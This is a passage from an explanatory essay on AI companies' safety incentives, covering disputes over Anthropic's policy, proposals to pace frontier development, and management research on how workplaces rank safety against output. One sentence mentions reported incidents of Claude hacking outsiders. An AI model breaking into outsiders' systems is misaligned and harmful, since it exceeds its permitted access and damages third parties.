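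On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February policy change. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They cannot all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic, so the number of signatures is evidence of distrust more than of any particular failure.

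Amodei had answered similar charges in October. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed nine things that seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's stated purpose, including the February rewrite, deals for $500 billion of computing power and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a letter in which it had played down incidents of Claude hacking outsiders. He defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and called the computing deals ordinary business.

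He mainly argued that Anthropic pursues a "race to the top", in which building powerful AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone. He wrote that this works far better if the company doing it is "at the frontier". He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

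These costs are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply maximise revenue, but weaker evidence that a company needs the leading models to have influence. Anthropic's clearest success in changing its rivals' behaviour came in late 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models on most benchmarks. In February 2026, when its models were much stronger, Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason to loosen its own promise, so they were influencing Anthropic.

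Being at the frontier gives Anthropic advantages that a smaller developer lacks. It can study dangerous abilities when they first appear, and METR could measure how much AI speeds up leading research only because a leading company gave it access. Lawmakers may also listen more readily to a firm that would itself bear the burden of a rule.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew the opposite conclusion in an October 2026 essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A safety researcher who stays may prevent a harmful launch, but also gives the company skill and respectability, and research that makes a model better behaved can make it easier to sell. The disagreement depends largely on what happens after someone leaves. The company becomes a little more reckless if a less worried person takes the job, but it may have to slow down if nobody suitable does.

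Events at OpenAI offer only limited support for Bengio's advice to leave. The Superalignment resignations of 2024 drew public attention, but OpenAI kept releasing models, and Jan Leike took his skills to Anthropic, a competitor. Bengio's advice would have a larger effect if many people left all the leading companies at once, but employees would then face the same coordination problem as the companies.

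### Attempts to change the competition

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies tried to solve that problem with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

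A firm gives up very little by agreeing this way. In the two-firm example, both firms prefer a joint slowdown, so both can sincerely recommend one while they continue. A better test is whether they accept rules that someone else enforces. If a government were certain to impose a $20 billion penalty on any firm that continued, continuing alone would be worth $44 billion instead of $64 billion, and continuing alongside the rival would be worth $15 billion instead of $35 billion. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, even for a firm that cared only about money.

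In November, Amodei moved towards enforcement with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such models arrive every six months, a 90-day wait would halve the time each one could be used to speed up work on its successor, though older models could still help.

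Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself. Large firms can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, but the waiting period would mainly bind the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. Calvin was suspicious because an earlier, leaked draft bill by Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law. He thought it would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. The power to block training in Amodei's November plan responds to that second objection, but its strength would depend on the wording of an actual bill.

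On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different mechanism, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance scores about 10.

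Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop at the permitted perplexity and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at programming or hacking, without changing the perplexity figure its rivals were monitoring.

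Any agreement will need some shared measurement, since no firm can rely on a promise it cannot check. Under the race model, exchanging figures without an agreement could do harm, because two companies that discover they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures before the companies had agreed on a limit.

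## What studies of organisations find about how safety is ranked

Academic researchers have also studied the conflict between safety and output. They recruited the workplaces and interviewees themselves, so their findings do not depend on leaks or lawsuits. Their best measurements come from factories. Research inside technology firms is newer and consists mainly of interviews.

### How workers learn what managers want

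Dov Zohar, of the Technion in Israel, begins with the conflicting instructions that employees receive. A factory may tell its workers to follow every safety procedure and also to meet the day's production target. When they can't do both, they watch what their managers do. If a supervisor tells them to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind, they conclude that speed ranks higher, even if official policy puts safety first. One incident proves little, so workers look for a pattern and discuss what they have seen with colleagues. The shared view they form is the safety climate, and it guides their behaviour because they use it to judge what managers are likely to reward.

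Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, tested whether that view comes from the top of the company or from the direct supervisor. They surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants in the metal, food, plastics and chemical industries. Workers rated top management on 16 statements, such as whether it reacted quickly to reports of hazards, and rated their direct supervisor on another 16. Over the next three months, observers checked each group seven times at random and recorded how much of the workers' behaviour was safe, including how they handled machines and whether they used protective equipment.

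On average, 66% of the observed behaviour was safe. Groups behaved somewhat more safely in plants where workers thought top management cared about safety, but workers' ratings of top management explained only about 5% of the differences between groups. When Zohar and Luria also accounted for how workers rated their own supervisor, the two ratings together explained 19%, and the rating of top management had no detectable effect of its own. The company's priorities apparently reached workers through supervisors. Supervisors hand out praise, criticism and good shifts every day, while pay rises and annual reviews are distant and uncertain. Microsoft uses performance reviews to promote security, so it relies on the slower kind of incentive.

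Supervisors in the same company differed in how they applied its rules. They differed less where workers agreed about top management's priorities and where detailed procedures governed the work, although both effects were small. Of the groups whose safety climate differed most from their company's, 84% scored higher than the company. Zohar and Luria inferred that top managers tolerate stricter supervisors more readily than laxer ones, perhaps only while the extra care does not reduce output too much. If that condition applies, the supervisor's freedom resembles a cap rule. The 84% figure needs some caution because workers gave supervisors a lower average score than top management (3.37 out of 5 against 3.69). The two results are hard to reconcile unless the comparison adjusted for the difference between the two questionnaires.

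The study's main strength is that observers, not the workers themselves, judged how safely people behaved. But it cannot prove that supervisors caused the differences, since people in a group that already works safely may think better of their supervisor. The plants also agreed to take part, so the worst ones may be missing. Zohar and Luria had earlier tested the central idea more directly in army units. They found that how often leaders chose safety when it conflicted with the mission predicted the unit's safety climate.

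### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

A manager can also weaken safety work by rewarding something else, without deciding against safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One example is teaching, where tests measure basic skills fairly well but don't measure curiosity or creative thinking.

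The employee's pay has two parts:

pay = fixed sum + (reward × measured output)

An invented example shows how rewarding growth work affects safety work. An engineer splits a 40-hour week between growth features and safety fixes. Each hour on growth adds one unit to a metric, and the firm pays her a fixed $2,000 plus a reward for each unit. If the reward is zero, this is an ordinary salary. Nobody measures the safety work, but she takes some pride in it. Her first hour of safety work is worth $40 to her, and each further hour is worth $2 less than the one before. She does safety work until another hour of it is worth less to her than the reward for an hour of growth work.

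| Reward per unit | Hours on growth | Hours on safety | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $2,000 |
| $10 | 25 | 15 | $2,250 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | $2,600 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | $3,600 |

The engineer cares about safety equally in the first and last rows. A manager who saw only the metric would conclude that the reward had doubled her output.

This result holds only if working more on one task makes further work on the other harder for the employee, as it does when the working week is fixed. When the tasks help each other, a stronger reward for the measured task can also increase work on the other. Automated software tests, for example, may both speed up releases and catch security flaws.

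The effect is stronger if safety work lowers the metric. Suppose each hour of safety work reduces the engineer's metric by half a unit. With a reward of $20, moving an hour from growth to safety now costs her $30, and she does five hours of safety work instead of ten.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it. In one of their proofs, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract of the type they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. At a technology firm, a fixed salary does not protect unmeasured work in the same way if promotions depend on measured work, because a promotion is also a reward.

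An employer can also protect the unmeasured task by restricting the work that competes with it, as Microsoft did in 2002 when it stopped development for security training. Or it can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a second, and give strong rewards only in the first. A firm does roughly this when it creates a separate safety team. But this works only if the tasks can be separated, and a safety team often still needs a product team's engineers to make a fix.

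The model is theoretical, and the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for it is indirect and does not concern safety. In fast food, for instance, franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the model, because a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else.

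### Work whose success nobody sees

Even a firm with sensible rewards may cut back on prevention because the cut appears to work at first. For *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) built a simulation from more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals, oil and telecommunications.

A team that falls behind its target can work longer hours or improve the way it works. Once people have no more hours to give, they find time by skipping maintenance, training or documentation, which raises output at once but does damage that shows up later. Suppose a software team spends 80 of its 100 weekly hours on new features and 20 on maintenance. If it drops the maintenance, its output rises by 25%. If neglect then makes each hour 3% less productive every month, output falls below its old level in the eighth month. By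 then, the team will have looked successful in two quarterly reviews. Going back to 20 hours of maintenance at that point would at first reduce output to more than a fifth below its original level, so a manager under pressure has a strong reason to put it off. Repenning and Sterman call this situation the capability trap.

Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how well pressure works. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, pressure from above adds six hours of output per person a week, two from extra effort and four from skipped improvement work. A manager who cannot see the skipped work will think the pressure was three times as effective as it was, and will apply more when output drops again. Firms then promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people favour others like themselves. Staff also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly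 progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects in the hope that someone else's would be discovered first.

The chemical company Du Pont provides the best evidence that a firm can escape. In 1991 it found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, and that its equipment was running 10% to 15% less of the time. Du Pont used a simulation game to show staff that planned maintenance raises costs before it lowers them. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not assigned at random, so those that joined may already have had better managers.

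A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same programme in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers who had played the game expected this and continued. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, but 1991 was three years before the programme began, and BP's threat to close the refinery in 1996 gave the remaining staff another reason to improve it. The figures also came from people at BP who were promoting the method.

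Both companies eventually recovered their investment because they had been paying for the breakdowns. A social network pays for very little of the harm that a better-designed feed would prevent, so its managers could wait through a period of higher costs and still see no gain. Pumps also fail often enough that a plant can count the failures it has avoided, which is much harder to do with rare disasters.

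### What staff at technology companies report

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people in 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency and the prevention of harm by AI systems. Eleven of them volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble explaining it in their performance evaluations. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release. Most organisations acted after pressure from the press or regulators, and staff learned to use the fear of such pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?"

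Formal jobs have since become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. The studies mostly described improvised work by individual advocates until about 2022, but since 2023 they have more often described dedicated roles and routine fairness tests. At some companies, employees' own targets now include documenting how a model performs. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The reliance on volunteers in 2019 is therefore a poor guide to staffing today, though the review found that support from employers remains uneven.

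Employees can be responsible for AI ethics without having any control over the launch date. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on AI ethics. Product teams were usually friendly, but they often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. One interviewee summed up the typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Frequent reorganisations, which left one intern with three bosses in three months, made matters worse because ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done.

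Metrics caused trouble in both studies. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed often had to express their results as clicks, new users or departing users, which did not capture what they were trying to achieve. The intern with three bosses, who had worked at a company that depended on engagement, had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw proof strong enough. Another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been told early on that if a chief executive ever made ethics one of the company's main metrics, "that would have just changed everything". That prediction fits the two-task model, but this would work only if the new metric measured something real, and several interviewees doubted that anyone could reduce fairness to a number.

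These accounts come mostly from people who want companies to do more. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025; final version June 2026) instead interviewed 25 product managers, mostly in the technology industry, for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs about their use of generative AI. One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77% named uncertainty about what responsible use looks like as a problem, compared with 37% who named a lack of incentives. Unclear instructions may be a more common obstacle than a direct conflict with growth, although people may also find it easier to admit confusion than to say that their employer rewards them for ignoring the problem.

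Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power. The product managers saw themselves as carrying out senior leaders' standards, and some assumed that another team had already checked for harm, so a risk can pass through such a company without anyone deciding to accept it.

In the survey, the odds of taking each of eight precautions were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high among respondents who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI. The proportional increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if 20% of people without committed leaders tested for bias, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that 50% of those with committed leaders did so, which is two and a half times as many. Each respondent reported both their leaders' attitude and the precautions, so someone who likes their employer may have answered both questions favourably. Fewer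 than half of the respondents called themselves product managers, only a fifth worked in information technology, and many may have used AI tools without building any. The result supports the claim that leaders matter, but it is weak evidence of their effect at a company like Meta or OpenAI.

Two other studies report similar findings. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that AI practitioners in several industries described workplaces that put speed and measurable results ahead of ethical reflection, and attributes this more to incentives than to indifference. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four AI organisations and finds that competition weakened ethical oversight at all of them, although each had formal commitments and none openly rejected them. This is consistent with the race models. But competition increased at all four, so the comparison cannot show what would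 have happened without that increase.

The interview studies have a serious weakness because the people who agree to talk are unlikely to be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those refusals could hide the worst companies, while people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. One of the few outsiders they interviewed, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Critics had repeatedly alleged racial bias in that company's algorithms. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used interviews, only two ran controlled experiments and only nine included participants from Asia. The obstacles are probably real, because separate groups of researchers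 keep hearing about them, but nobody knows how often they change a decision.

### From factories to software

Software engineers probably judge their managers' priorities much as factory workers do. They too receive official policies that conflict with their targets, and they see which projects a team lead drops when a deadline approaches. Repenning and Sterman found the capability trap in product development as well as on production lines. In one of their cases, engineers saved time by not documenting their designs, so colleagues could not reuse them.

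A factory worker who skips a precaution may lose a hand, and the supervisor knows that worker personally. This could be one reason why most of the unusual groups in Zohar and Luria's study were stricter than their company. A software team doesn't know the users its recommendation system harms, so its lead may have less reason to be stricter than the company requires.

Software work is also less repetitive than factory work. Detailed procedures made supervisors in the factories somewhat more alike, but few such procedures exist for designing a new feed or training a new kind of model, so teams at one software company may differ more in how they treat safety than groups in one factory. Frequent reorganisation could also prevent a stable climate from forming, since workers need to see a manager make many decisions before they can recognise a pattern.

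Technology firms measure growth far more precisely than most factories measure any part of their work, but they often measure harm badly or not at all. In the two-task model, a strong reward for one task does the most damage when that task is measured well and the other is measured badly.

Teams in a software company also differ greatly in how many people they can hurt. In a plant with ten similar groups, one careless group endangers roughly a tenth of the workforce, so an average across the groups summarises the plant fairly. At a social network, the few dozen engineers who control the main feed can affect more than a billion people. A survey there could find a healthy safety climate in nearly every team and still miss a poor one in the team that can do the most harm.
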